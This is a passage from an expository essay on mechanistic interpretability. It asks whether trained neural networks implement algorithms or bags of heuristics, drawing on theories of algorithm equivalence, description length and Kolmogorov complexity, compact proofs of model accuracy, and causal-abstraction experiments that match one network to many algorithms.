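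He also described two extremes. At one extreme, no two programs count as the same, so every program is its own algorithm, even one made of 500 disconnected rules. At the other, programs count as the same whenever they compute the same function. A lookup table for addition and the school method are then one algorithm, and the contrast with heuristics disappears for any network that never makes a mistake. An account that preserves the contrast has to draw the boundaries somewhere in between.

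Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise grouping of programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid used repeated subtraction, while textbooks usually use division and take the remainder. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, above or below, instead of the remainder. All three find that the greatest common divisor of 544 and 119 is 17, but they go through different intermediate numbers.

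| Version | Results along the way | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 68, 51, 17, 0 | 4 divisions |
| Nearest multiple | 51, 17, 0 | 3 divisions |
| Subtraction | 425, 306, 187, 68, 51, 17, 34, 17 | 8 subtractions |

Most mathematicians would call any of these Euclid's algorithm. Yet the subtraction version is slower, and a child who can subtract but not divide could use it. Whether the division and subtraction versions differ also depends on the machine. On a simple machine that represents a number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so a programmer who writes both versions for it can end up with the same program. Two versions that differ in one description can therefore be identical in a description closer to the hardware.

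Blass and colleagues also show that whether two programs count as the same algorithm can depend on what counts as a step. Suppose a decision tree has 63 yes-or-no questions. One program asks only six of them, because each answer determines the next question. A second program asks all 63 and looks up the result in a table with 2^63 rows, or about nine billion billion. If each program does all this in one step, the two are indistinguishable in a description that records only the state before and after the step. Blass and colleagues accept that they are the same algorithm under that description, but different algorithms once the description also records which questions each program asked. A researcher who treats each layer of a neural network as one step faces the same problem, because two layers can produce the same activity through very different amounts and kinds of work.

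Even with a fixed description, small changes can add up to a different algorithm. To put exam papers in alphabetical order, Blass divides them into piles small enough to sort by eye and then merges the piles in pairs. A class of 100 gives 32 piles of three or four. With one paper in each pile, this would be the standard method called mergesort, and with all the papers in one pile, it would be insertion sort, which places each new paper among those already in order. Few people would say that a slightly different pile size makes a new algorithm, but enough such changes turn insertion sort into mergesort.

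Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs count as the same algorithm should depend on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who has to run a program cares about its speed and memory use, while a mathematician who wants to extend it to new objects cares about the underlying idea. If they are right, interpretability researchers with different aims could reasonably count a network's algorithms differently. A researcher who wants to predict errors on unusual inputs might group together procedures that fail on the same inputs, while one who wants to edit the network might group procedures by the parts they share. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) similarly assumes a family of groupings that each capture the ordinary notion of an algorithm to some degree, rather than one correct grouping.

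### One program, many algorithms

Thomas Seiller, a computer scientist, abandons grouping in *Mathematical Informatics*. He defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, each labeled with an operation on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if one can obtain it by replacing every arrow with a smaller program that carries out the named operation. The definition does not specify how those smaller programs work.

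Seiller applies this to two versions of Euclid's algorithm. The coarser one has a step labelled "*x* mod *y*", the remainder when *x* is divided by *y*. The finer one replaces this step with a loop that subtracts *y* from *x* until the result is smaller than *y*. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, because the loop is one way of finding a remainder. The reverse isn't true, since a program could find the remainder by long division. The subtraction version is therefore a refinement of the remainder version, because it specifies how to find the remainder and the other doesn't.

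Mergesort works the same way. Its general form sorts both halves of a list and then merges them, but doesn't specify which half to sort first. One refinement sorts the left half first, another sorts the right half first, and a third sorts both at once. A program that sorts the left half first implements both its own refinement and the general form.

A single program can therefore implement a series of algorithms. If "find the greatest common divisor" counts as a basic operation, every correct program for the task implements an algorithm with one arrow. The program's own list of instructions is at the other end of the series, and is too long to pass Seiller's test of succinctness.

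On this view, a network can use many small rules and also use an algorithm. The lookahead adder implements a coarse algorithm, "find the carries, then add them in", and its 28 checks are how it does the first step. The two descriptions conflict only if someone claims that nothing between the individual rules and the whole function is worth calling a procedure. Finding many narrow neurons is not enough to support that claim. It is also hard to establish, because a researcher would have to rule out intermediate procedures that nobody has thought of.

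### Whether the middle level is a matter of fact

Marr meant the algorithmic level to describe what actually happens in a machine, so a researcher can't attribute just any procedure to it. Suppose that two cash registers always give the same totals, but one works in decimal digits and the other in binary. An engineer who opened them could find out which was which. On this view, if two procedures compute the same function, a machine is running at most one of them, unless it contains both. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) likewise treat the algorithmic level as an account of how a mechanism is organized and how it encodes information. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view of neural networks, arguing that they contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation can fit a model well or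 badly in a well-defined sense.

Seiller's ordering shows that the "at most one" principle needs an exception for algorithms that refine one another. Repeated subtraction and "take the remainder" are different algorithms, but a program can implement both because one refines the other. A program with only one way of finding remainders can't implement both repeated subtraction and long division, however, and which one it implements doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Blass and colleagues could still say that whether we call these one algorithm or two depends on our purposes, but that is a point about how to use the word "algorithm", and the two programs would still differ.

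A dispute in 2026 was about how much people know about this middle level. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel argue that it is wrong to call networks black boxes, because people designed and built them and know their mechanism, their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate. The computer scientist kripken points out in a reply (2026) that this knowledge belongs to Marr's top and bottom levels and doesn't include the algorithms that training produced.

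The essay's main example is a traditional chess program. Knowing that the program looks only three moves ahead helps an opponent beat it, because the opponent can prepare a threat that takes four. Knowing only that it plays chess, or having the computer on the table, doesn't help much. If the program can't calculate and relies on memorized positions, the opponent can play odd moves until the game reaches a position the program hasn't memorized. For kripken, memorizing is an algorithm too. On this view, the useful question about a network is which algorithm it uses, and "a bag of heuristics" is one possible answer.

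The chess example shows why the middle level matters in practice, but it doesn't quite establish that two procedures for the same function differ in fact. A program that looks three moves ahead will sometimes choose a different move from one that looks four ahead, so someone could tell them apart by their play alone. The cash registers do compute the same function, and an engineer comparing their procedures can look up which voltages the designers chose to stand for which digits. Nobody made such choices for a trained network, so a researcher has to propose a map from the network's activity to the variables of a procedure before asking whether the network follows it. There may still be a fact about which procedure the network is running, but only relative to some standard for acceptable maps.

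### Rules that describe the problem and not the mechanism

Sometimes an algorithm-like description is correct at the computational level and wrong at the algorithmic one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the human mind. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and many psychologists took such abilities as evidence that people think by applying explicit rules to symbols. Large neural networks now have comparable abilities, though no one built such rules into them. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are weak evidence about the mechanism that produces them. A system of logic or grammar may correctly describe the problem that people or networks are solving, while the mechanism is only a very close approximation to that system.

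They warn that using a formalism doesn't commit anyone to a particular level of explanation. Formal logic can state which conclusions follow from some premises, or it can serve as a hypothesis about the steps a person goes through. Similarly, the rules of Othello explain why Othello-GPT favours certain squares, since the network learned from games that followed them, but this doesn't show that any part of the network applies the rules as a player would. If the network turned out to contain a bag of approximate rules, the rules of the game would still be needed to explain why those approximate rules fit together as well as they do.

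Griffiths and colleagues don't claim to know what the mechanism is. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks implementing symbolic systems outright and networks being so different that talk of symbols is no use. The evidence they review from inside language models is mixed. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Small changes in syntax can break it, which makes it look like a narrow heuristic. But some of its components do a general job, such as copying any earlier word. These parts are more general than the circuit they belong to, unlike those of the lookahead adder, which are narrow but form a general whole. Smaller pieces of a network are therefore not always more like heuristics.

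Saying that a network "approximates" an algorithm also requires explaining what "approximates" means. Under Seiller's definition, a program either implements an algorithm or it doesn't. Othello-GPT occasionally makes illegal moves, so by this definition it doesn't implement any algorithm that always chooses a legal one, however orderly its workings are. As future work, Seiller proposes defining implementation up to some error, as well as a distance between algorithms. Blass and colleagues had already noted that nobody has a natural measure of distance between programs.

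## Description length as the criterion

One way to avoid the problem of counting algorithms is to measure description length. On this proposal, a computation is an algorithm if it has a description much shorter than a list of its parts, and a bag of heuristics otherwise. The school method of addition easily meets this criterion, but a telephone directory doesn't. The Othello group had something like this in mind when they contrasted heuristics with a crisp algorithm. But whether a description is short depends on the language it is written in, so that language has to be specified first.

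### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the data and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. If the data is a record of a million fair coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it.

The figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives it, is

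$$C_U(x) \le C_T(x) + b_T \quad \text{for all } x$$

Here *C*_T(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x* on some machine T, and U is a universal machine, which can imitate any other. The constant *b*_T is the length of an interpreter that, placed in front of a program written for T, lets U run it, so it doesn't depend on *x*. The complexity of any data therefore differs by at most a fixed number of bits between two general-purpose languages such as LISP and Python. Kolmogorov thought this was good enough for long texts. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his remark that the complexity of *War and Peace* is, in effect, uniquely defined.

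Many tasks in interpretability research are small, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that the theorem is of little use for small samples, because the constant can be larger than the differences one wants to measure. For example, a table of all the sums of two whole numbers below 100 takes 10 kilobytes, and many interpreters are longer than that.

### A rule plus its exceptions

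Most data are neither perfectly regular nor patternless, and a two-part code suits such cases. The first part states a hypothesis *H*, and the second gives whatever one still needs to recover the data *D* once *H* is known. The total length is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

For a procedure that is usually right, *H* is the rule and the second part lists the exceptions. A better rule takes more bits to state but leaves fewer exceptions. A description can be nearly all rule, nearly all exceptions, or anything in between, so the difference between an algorithm and a list is a matter of degree.

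The total description length for a network doesn't determine how much of it is rule and how much is exceptions. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a hypothesis that allows only the actual data can always reach the minimum, but it puts everything in the rule and leaves no exceptions. The aim is therefore to find a simple rule that keeps the total close to the minimum.

### Two-digit addition in bits

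We can measure the earlier example of adding two numbers below 100 this way, using a simple machine that can pick out digits, compare numbers and look up entries in stored tables, but can't add. Each stored entry takes as many bits as the largest entry in its table. Each instruction takes 16 bits, four for the operation and four for each of up to three registers, the slots that hold intermediate values.

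The full table has 10,000 sums. The largest is 198, which needs eight bits, so the table takes 80,000 bits.

The digit procedure stores 100 digit sums. Each takes five bits, four for the final digit and one for the carry, so the table takes 500 bits. The program has five instructions. The first looks up the sum of the two units digits, and the second looks up the sum of the two tens digits. The third uses the table again to add the carry from the units to the tens digit of that sum. The fourth is a lookup that combines the remaining carries into the hundreds digit, and the fifth outputs the answer. The instructions take 80 bits, for a total of 580.

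The case split falls in between, at 3,600 bits, with four bits for each of its 100 last-digit rules and eight for each of its 400 size rules. Making the size rules' blocks ten wide reduces the number of size rules to 100 and the total to 1,200 bits, but most pairs then have two possible answers. If the machine always picks the smaller answer, it gets 5,500 of the 10,000 pairs right.

We can fix this by storing one extra bit for each pair to mark which of the two answers is correct, which adds 10,000 bits. But the smaller answer is wrong exactly when the units carry, so the extra bit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. We therefore need only 100 extra bits, one for each pair of last digits.

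| Description | Stored data in bits | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 80,000 | All |
| Coarse rules, one repair bit per pair | 11,200 | All |
| Fine rules | 3,600 | All |
| Coarse rules, one repair bit per pair of last digits | 1,300 | All |
| Coarse rules alone | 1,200 | 55% |
| Digit table with carrying | 500 | All |

Each method also needs a few instructions. The fine rules are about 22 times shorter than the table and about six times longer than the digit procedure, so whether they count as an algorithm depends on what ratio qualifies as "much shorter".

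The figures also depend on what the machine can do in one step. If it could add and subtract 1, the counting loop would need about five instructions, or 80 bits, and no table. If it could add two numbers directly, two instructions would be enough. For sums below 100, the constant could easily exceed the roughly 3,000 bits that separate the fine rules from the digit procedure. These choices matter less with longer numbers, because the table grows enormously while the digit procedure needs little more than a loop, and no reasonable interpreter is long enough to make up the difference.

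### The function and the mechanism

These figures measure how briefly one can specify a function, meaning which output goes with which input. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a function's description length as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs get the same figure. The dispute about heuristics is instead about the length of the shortest faithful description of how a particular network computes its outputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes a language model's function from the process behind it, and treats the process as the subject of interpretability.

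The description of a network's function can be short even when the description of its mechanism is long. For example, a network might add some pairs of numbers below 100 by the digit procedure and retrieve stored answers for the rest, with no pattern to which pairs it handles each way. Its sums are always right, so 580 bits still specify the function. A faithful description of the mechanism also has to record the route for each pair, which takes up to 10,000 more bits. We need those bits to predict which sums would go wrong if someone damaged the digit table.

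A complete description of the mechanism also specifies the function, since anyone who has it can run the mechanism and get the outputs. The shortest description of the function therefore can't be longer than the shortest description of the mechanism by more than a small constant.

This distinction raises a difficulty for the proposal, which would count a plain lookup table as an algorithm. A short program can print the full table of sums, so "print the sums, store them, look up the answer" is a short and faithful description of a device that only looks up answers. Description length doesn't measure how few sums depend on each stored entry. A long description of the mechanism is therefore better evidence for a bag of heuristics than a short description is against a lookup table.

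### Why most large programs have no short description

The succinctness test in *Mathematical Informatics* requires a program of size *n* to have an algorithm of size at most *f*(*n*), where *f*(*n*)/*n* tends to zero as *n* grows. For example, *f*(*n*) could be √*n* but not *n*/2. Seiller states that the proportion of programs of size *n* that pass the test also tends to zero.

There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of at most a thousand bits. Each description can stand for at most one string, so almost all the strings have no description that short. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits or more.

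The count requires an assumption that isn't in Seiller's basic definition of an algorithm. He lets the label on an arrow stand for any program, so a diagram with a single arrow fits every program, and every large program is then succinct. The count works only if we fix a list of basic operations and a procedure that turns each algorithm into one definite program. Seiller mentions such a procedure when he connects succinctness to Kolmogorov complexity. The result therefore depends on which basic operations we choose, as the bit counts for addition did.

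Given that assumption, the result concerns typical programs, and trained networks aren't typical. Seiller claims only that "generic parameter configurations" should not be expected to have succinct algorithms, and leaves open whether training produces them. A trained network usually has one kind of fairly short description. A program containing the training code, the training data and the random seed will print the network's exact weights, provided that the arithmetic is repeatable. For Othello-GPT, a short program can also generate the data, since the games consist of random legal moves. The network's 25 million parameters take up 800 million bits at 32 bits each, and the program that produces them should be far shorter.

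But the recipe describes how Othello-GPT was made, not how it chooses a move. Someone who wanted to know what a particular neuron does would still have to run the training and study the result. So the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is the wrong measure for this dispute. A useful measure would count only descriptions that follow the steps of the computation, and researchers would have to agree on which descriptions do that.

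### Inputs covered per bit

A proposal from April 2026 looks at how far a description reaches as well as how long it is. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, gives each system a score of

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where *C* is the length of the system's full description in bits. Choi defines *N* as the number of independent outputs the system can produce, but the worked examples count the inputs it covers. The two aren't the same. The hundred products of two single digits, for example, include only 37 different numbers.

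Choi compares two ways to multiply. A table of the hundred single-digit products takes about 700 bits and scores 0.0095. The standard written method uses that table plus about 100 bits of rules, or 800 bits in total, and scores 0.0083 on the same problems. For numbers of up to two digits, a table needs 10,000 entries, which Choi estimates at 70,000 bits. The formula gives it a score of 0.00019, though the paper prints 0.00005. The written method still takes 800 bits and now scores 0.017. As the numbers get longer, the table's score falls towards zero while the method's rises without limit.

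At one digit the table scores better than the algorithm, so the score at a single size doesn't distinguish the two. Choi therefore uses how the score changes with size. A system memorizes if its description grows with the number of outputs, and knows its domain if its description stays the same length as outputs are added. This works well for written procedures, but a circuit that adds *n*-bit numbers needs more gates as *n* grows, so its score stays roughly constant. Choi concludes that such a circuit computes sums without knowing addition. Uniformity had the same problem, because it is also a property of a whole family of circuits rather than of a single circuit. Othello-GPT accepts at most 60 moves, so its task has no larger version on which to measure how the score changes.

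Choi also leaves correctness out of the score. A written method that omits carrying would cover just as many inputs with slightly fewer bits, so it would score higher than the correct one. The score measures how many inputs a method covers and how short its description is. It doesn't measure whether the method is guaranteed to give correct answers, which many people expect of an algorithm.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

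Researchers can test an explanation of a network by using it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of the mechanism to avoid checking every input.

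The network gives each number a weight, called attention, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each step up in the number's value. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates. The medium-length proof in the table below splits the network into three paths, one that sets the weights, one that copies the numbers and one that bypasses both. The combined output is a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on inputs that mix them. The shortest of the three proofs also relies on attention depending almost entirely on a number's size.

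| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Separate the paths | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Use the full mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof requires about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The proof has to assume the worst about any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover, so gaps and errors in the explanation weaken the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a similar later result, in which Wu and colleagues got a tighter bound from a more detailed explanation without lengthening the proof.

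These proofs are about the network's mechanism, unlike the shortest program for the function. "Keep the largest number seen so far" is a short program for the task, but we can't use it to prove anything about a network until we connect it to the weights. A network that used many unrelated rules would probably need a long proof, because each rule would need its own check.

A long proof doesn't show that a network uses unrelated rules, though. Gross and colleagues also tried replacing each of three matrices behind the attention weights with a simple approximation. The actual errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way they could combine, so its guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up. Most people would call weighting numbers by size and copying the largest an algorithm, but the part of the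 network that does this contains what looks like noise, which makes a short and tight proof hard to find.

Later work uses crosscoders to try to automate these proofs. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes the activity in several layers of a model as a combination of features from one shared list. In principle, this description can replace an explanation written by a person, but in practice the method gives a meaningful guarantee only for a single layer, not for a whole model.

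The same experiments show how much the description can affect the apparent simplicity of the parts. They used crosscoders trained on one small language model, some in the usual way and some with a penalty that favoured a single dominant feature at each neuron. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron for each input preserved 10% of the performance that the full description recovered when the crosscoder was ordinary, and 63% when it was trained with a moderate penalty. The language model was the same, so the difference came from the description. Too strong a penalty made the full description less accurate, which limits how far a researcher can simplify in this way.

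### Five hundred neurons and one integral

A layer with hundreds of different neurons can follow a single formula. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the network's layer of 512 neurons and what comes out, but had checked the layer itself only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues don't count this as an explanation of how the layer works, because it amounts to writing out a table of inputs and outputs.

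They found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, meaning that its input rises and falls in a wave as the two numbers change. A neuron also has an angle *φ*, which fixes where in the wave it responds, and the angle of its effect on the output is almost exactly 2*φ*. This pattern makes the layer's sum over neurons an approximation to an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

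Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer, *k* sets the frequency, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and adding these areas approximates the total area. No single neuron computes the sum, and a researcher who listed what each neuron responds to would get a long list of narrow patterns.

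The formula doesn't determine everything about the layer. At one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring angles averaged 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as uneven as random placement would be. A description of the layer therefore has to list each neuron's angle, along with its frequency and the width of its rectangle. That is roughly 1,500 numbers, compared with the layer's 131,072 weights, and it still leaves out some smaller effects. The description consists of a short formula and a much longer list of details, while the function itself, adding and taking the remainder, can be described in one line.

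Yip and colleagues also used the formula to prove an upper bound on the layer's relative error in approximating the integral, without checking every input. The bound was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. It was loose because they couldn't find a quick way to calculate how gaps between some rectangles cancel overlaps between others. The pattern also appeared in other networks. In 100 of their 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and for 82% of the frequencies in those networks the actual errors were all below 10%.

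### Ruling out a shorter description

Before Yip and colleagues found the integral, someone could have argued that the layer had no short description. Producing a short description is enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can do this because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Choi cites Gregory Chaitin's stronger result that no formal system can prove that a string's complexity is above a certain level, even though almost all long strings are above it.

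Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above a billion bits, and then prints that string. The program might be only a few thousand bits long. Since the program is a description of the string, the string's complexity is at most a few thousand bits, and the proof was wrong. A reliable proof system therefore cannot contain such a proof.

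Narrowing the question allows more progress. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents methods that find circuits in image-recognition networks and guarantee that they are minimal, under several definitions of "minimal". This is possible because a circuit is a selection from a finite set of components. The guarantee rules out a smaller selection, but it does not rule out a formula that generates the selected components, such as the one behind the lookahead adder's 28 checks.

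The claim that a network is a bag of heuristics is therefore safer when it means that nobody has found a shorter description after a serious search. In the addition example, the 10,000 repair bits look like a long list of exceptions until someone sorts them by last digit and sees that they are just the carry. A researcher who stopped before sorting them would have reported an approximate rule with thousands of special cases.

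### How much error to allow

The verdict can also depend on how much error a researcher tolerates. The coarse rules for addition give either the right sum or one that is exactly ten too low. If sums only need to be within ten, 1,200 bits are enough and there are no exceptions, but the same rules fail on 45% of pairs if sums must be exact.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) favours lossy compression, which keeps a model's most important behaviour and drops the rest to isolate its core mechanisms. This makes short descriptions easier to find, but someone has to decide which behaviour is important. Othello-GPT's top choice is illegal in roughly 0.01% of cases. If a researcher ignores those cases, the rules of Othello give a very short description of the legality of its choices. If those cases count, the description also needs a rule that predicts them or a list of exceptions,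 and there are far too many possible games for a list. The illegal moves are also some of the best evidence that the network relies on approximate rules, so ignoring them can make a bag of heuristics look like an exact algorithm.

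## Experiments that match one network to several algorithms

A researcher who thinks that a network runs a particular algorithm can test this by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should under that algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this test formal. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm's variables. The researcher matches interventions using an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activity into values of those variables. In 2025 two groups showed that, depending on the map, a single network can pass the test for several algorithms, and that with a flexible enough map it can pass for almost any.

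### Testing a two-step function

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a function of four bits as an example. The algorithm sets *B*₁ to 1 if the first two bits are equal and to 0 otherwise. It sets *B*₂ in the same way from the last two bits. It then outputs 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Their network has two hidden layers of four neurons. In the first hidden layer, one neuron computes the first bit minus the second, and another computes the reverse. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so both neurons are 0 if the bits are equal, and one is 1 if they differ. The alignment map sets *B*₁ to 1 when these two neurons have the same value, and it reads *B*₂ from the other two neurons in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

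An interchange intervention uses activation patching, from a source input to a base input, to test an algorithm's prediction about a network. Suppose the base is 1101 and the source is 0111. In the base, *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0, so the output is 0. In the source, *B*₁ is 0. If we copy *B*₁ from the source into the base, both variables are 0 and the algorithm predicts an output of 1. Copying the activations of the two corresponding neurons in the network also gives an output of 1.

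The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b}\big]$$

Here *X* is the set of inputs, *b* is the base and *s* is the source. *N* and *A* are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. Four bits give 16 inputs and so 256 pairs of base and source. With the map above, the network and the algorithm agree on all 256. If we match *B*₁ to only one of its two neurons, they agree on 176 pairs, or 69%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a partly wrong map can score well above chance.

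*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions isn't enough to locate each variable in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of neurons for each variable, as *B*₁ and *B*₂ have here.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

In the earlier example, one neuron in a layer holds *x* + *y* and another holds *x* − *y*. If the rest of the network squares both numbers, subtracts the second square from the first and divides by four, the output is *xy*, because (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*. For *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2, and the output is (16 − 4)/4 = 3.

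We can describe the same activity along axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{(x+y)+(x-y)}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,x \qquad v = \frac{(x+y)-(x-y)}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,y$$

The layer holds a sum and a difference in the neurons' basis, and the algorithm compares their squares. Rotating the basis gives the two original numbers, each scaled by √2, and the algorithm then multiplies them. The network passes the interchange test for both algorithms. The table shows what happens when the base input is 3 and 1 and we copy in the first coordinate from a run on 7 and 2.

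| Basis | Coordinates before | Coordinates after | Output | Predicted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4 and 2 | 9 and 2 | 19.25 | (9² − 2²)/4 |
| Rotated axes | 4.24 and 1.41 | 9.90 and 1.41 | 7 | 7 × 1 |

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that takes four bits. It computes whether the first two are equal, then computes the final answer directly from all four, without ever storing whether the last two are equal. But the first result and the final answer together determine the missing one, so a reversible change of variables turns this circuit into the two-step algorithm.

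One reason to prefer the neurons' basis is that it gives the simplest account of the network's nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. In the multiplication example, the network squares the sum and the difference, and no component multiplies *x* by *y*. ReLU likewise sets each neuron's negative values to zero, and on rotated axes that cut-off would depend on both coordinates.

The argument is weaker elsewhere in the network, because the matrices that connect layers can read any direction as easily as a single neuron. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that one can change the basis of a circuit's hidden variables, adjust the functions between them to fit, and still have a faithful circuit. The nonlinearity also doesn't determine which neurons to group into a variable, and each variable in the four-bit network needed two. Many researchers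 also think that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, an idea called superposition. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) explains that if this is true, the directions that represent concepts would not simply be the neurons' axes.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards of interpretability research. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

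In one search, they started from the network and looked for circuits that gave the right answers without the rest of it, then for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activity. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to each, or about 45,500 in all. In the other, they started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

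Some of these explanations are counted separately even though they differ little. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. In many of them, the first hidden layer computes NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only if both are 0. One neuron in the next layer can be read as either "NAND or NOR" or a plain copy of NAND. These two gates would give different outputs only if NOR were 1 while NAND was 0, which never happens.

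The same neuron can also be read as "NAND and not NOR", which is XOR. The readings put the boundary between 0 and 1 at different levels of activity. The neuron has three levels, for zero, one and two inputs equal to 1, but a logic gate has only two output values, so each reading has to merge two of the levels. If the search had allowed variables with three values, the single description "how many inputs are 1" would have covered both readings. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from choosing to describe the network in logic gates, but this doesn't explain why the same formula fits different groups of neurons.

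Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks, using other two-input functions and hidden layers of two to five neurons. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had just one mapping. The circuit readings are undercounted because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

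Spare capacity may be part of the cause. When the group trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. A language model uses the same neurons for many tasks, so it might allow fewer explanations per neuron than a network trained only on XOR. It also has vastly more neurons, too many to search exhaustively. The group's most realistic case was a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

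### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Méloux and colleagues considered only explanations built from logic gates and groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any alignment map that is reversible and works on one layer at a time. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

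- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, which may be infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The first assumption holds for text, and Sutter and colleagues argue that the others are reasonable for most networks people study. They also show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption, if one ignores numerical rounding.

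Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose a network that meets the assumptions adds numbers below 100 by storing all 10,000 sums. Its activity on 36 + 47 differs from its activity on any other pair, so a flexible map can identify the pair and label the activity "carry 1". If a researcher changes the label to "carry 0", the school method gives 73. The map then has to turn the new label back into activity, and it can use any activity that makes the network output 73. The network therefore counts as using the school method, although only the map computes the carry.

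So without limits on the map, the interchange test can't distinguish a lookup table from an algorithm. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not whether anyone could find one from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting.

To find out, they trained maps of different complexity on a version of the two-step equality task that uses lists of four numbers instead of bits. The network had three layers, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The simplest maps used the neurons as they were, the next allowed rotations, and the most complex were neural networks themselves.

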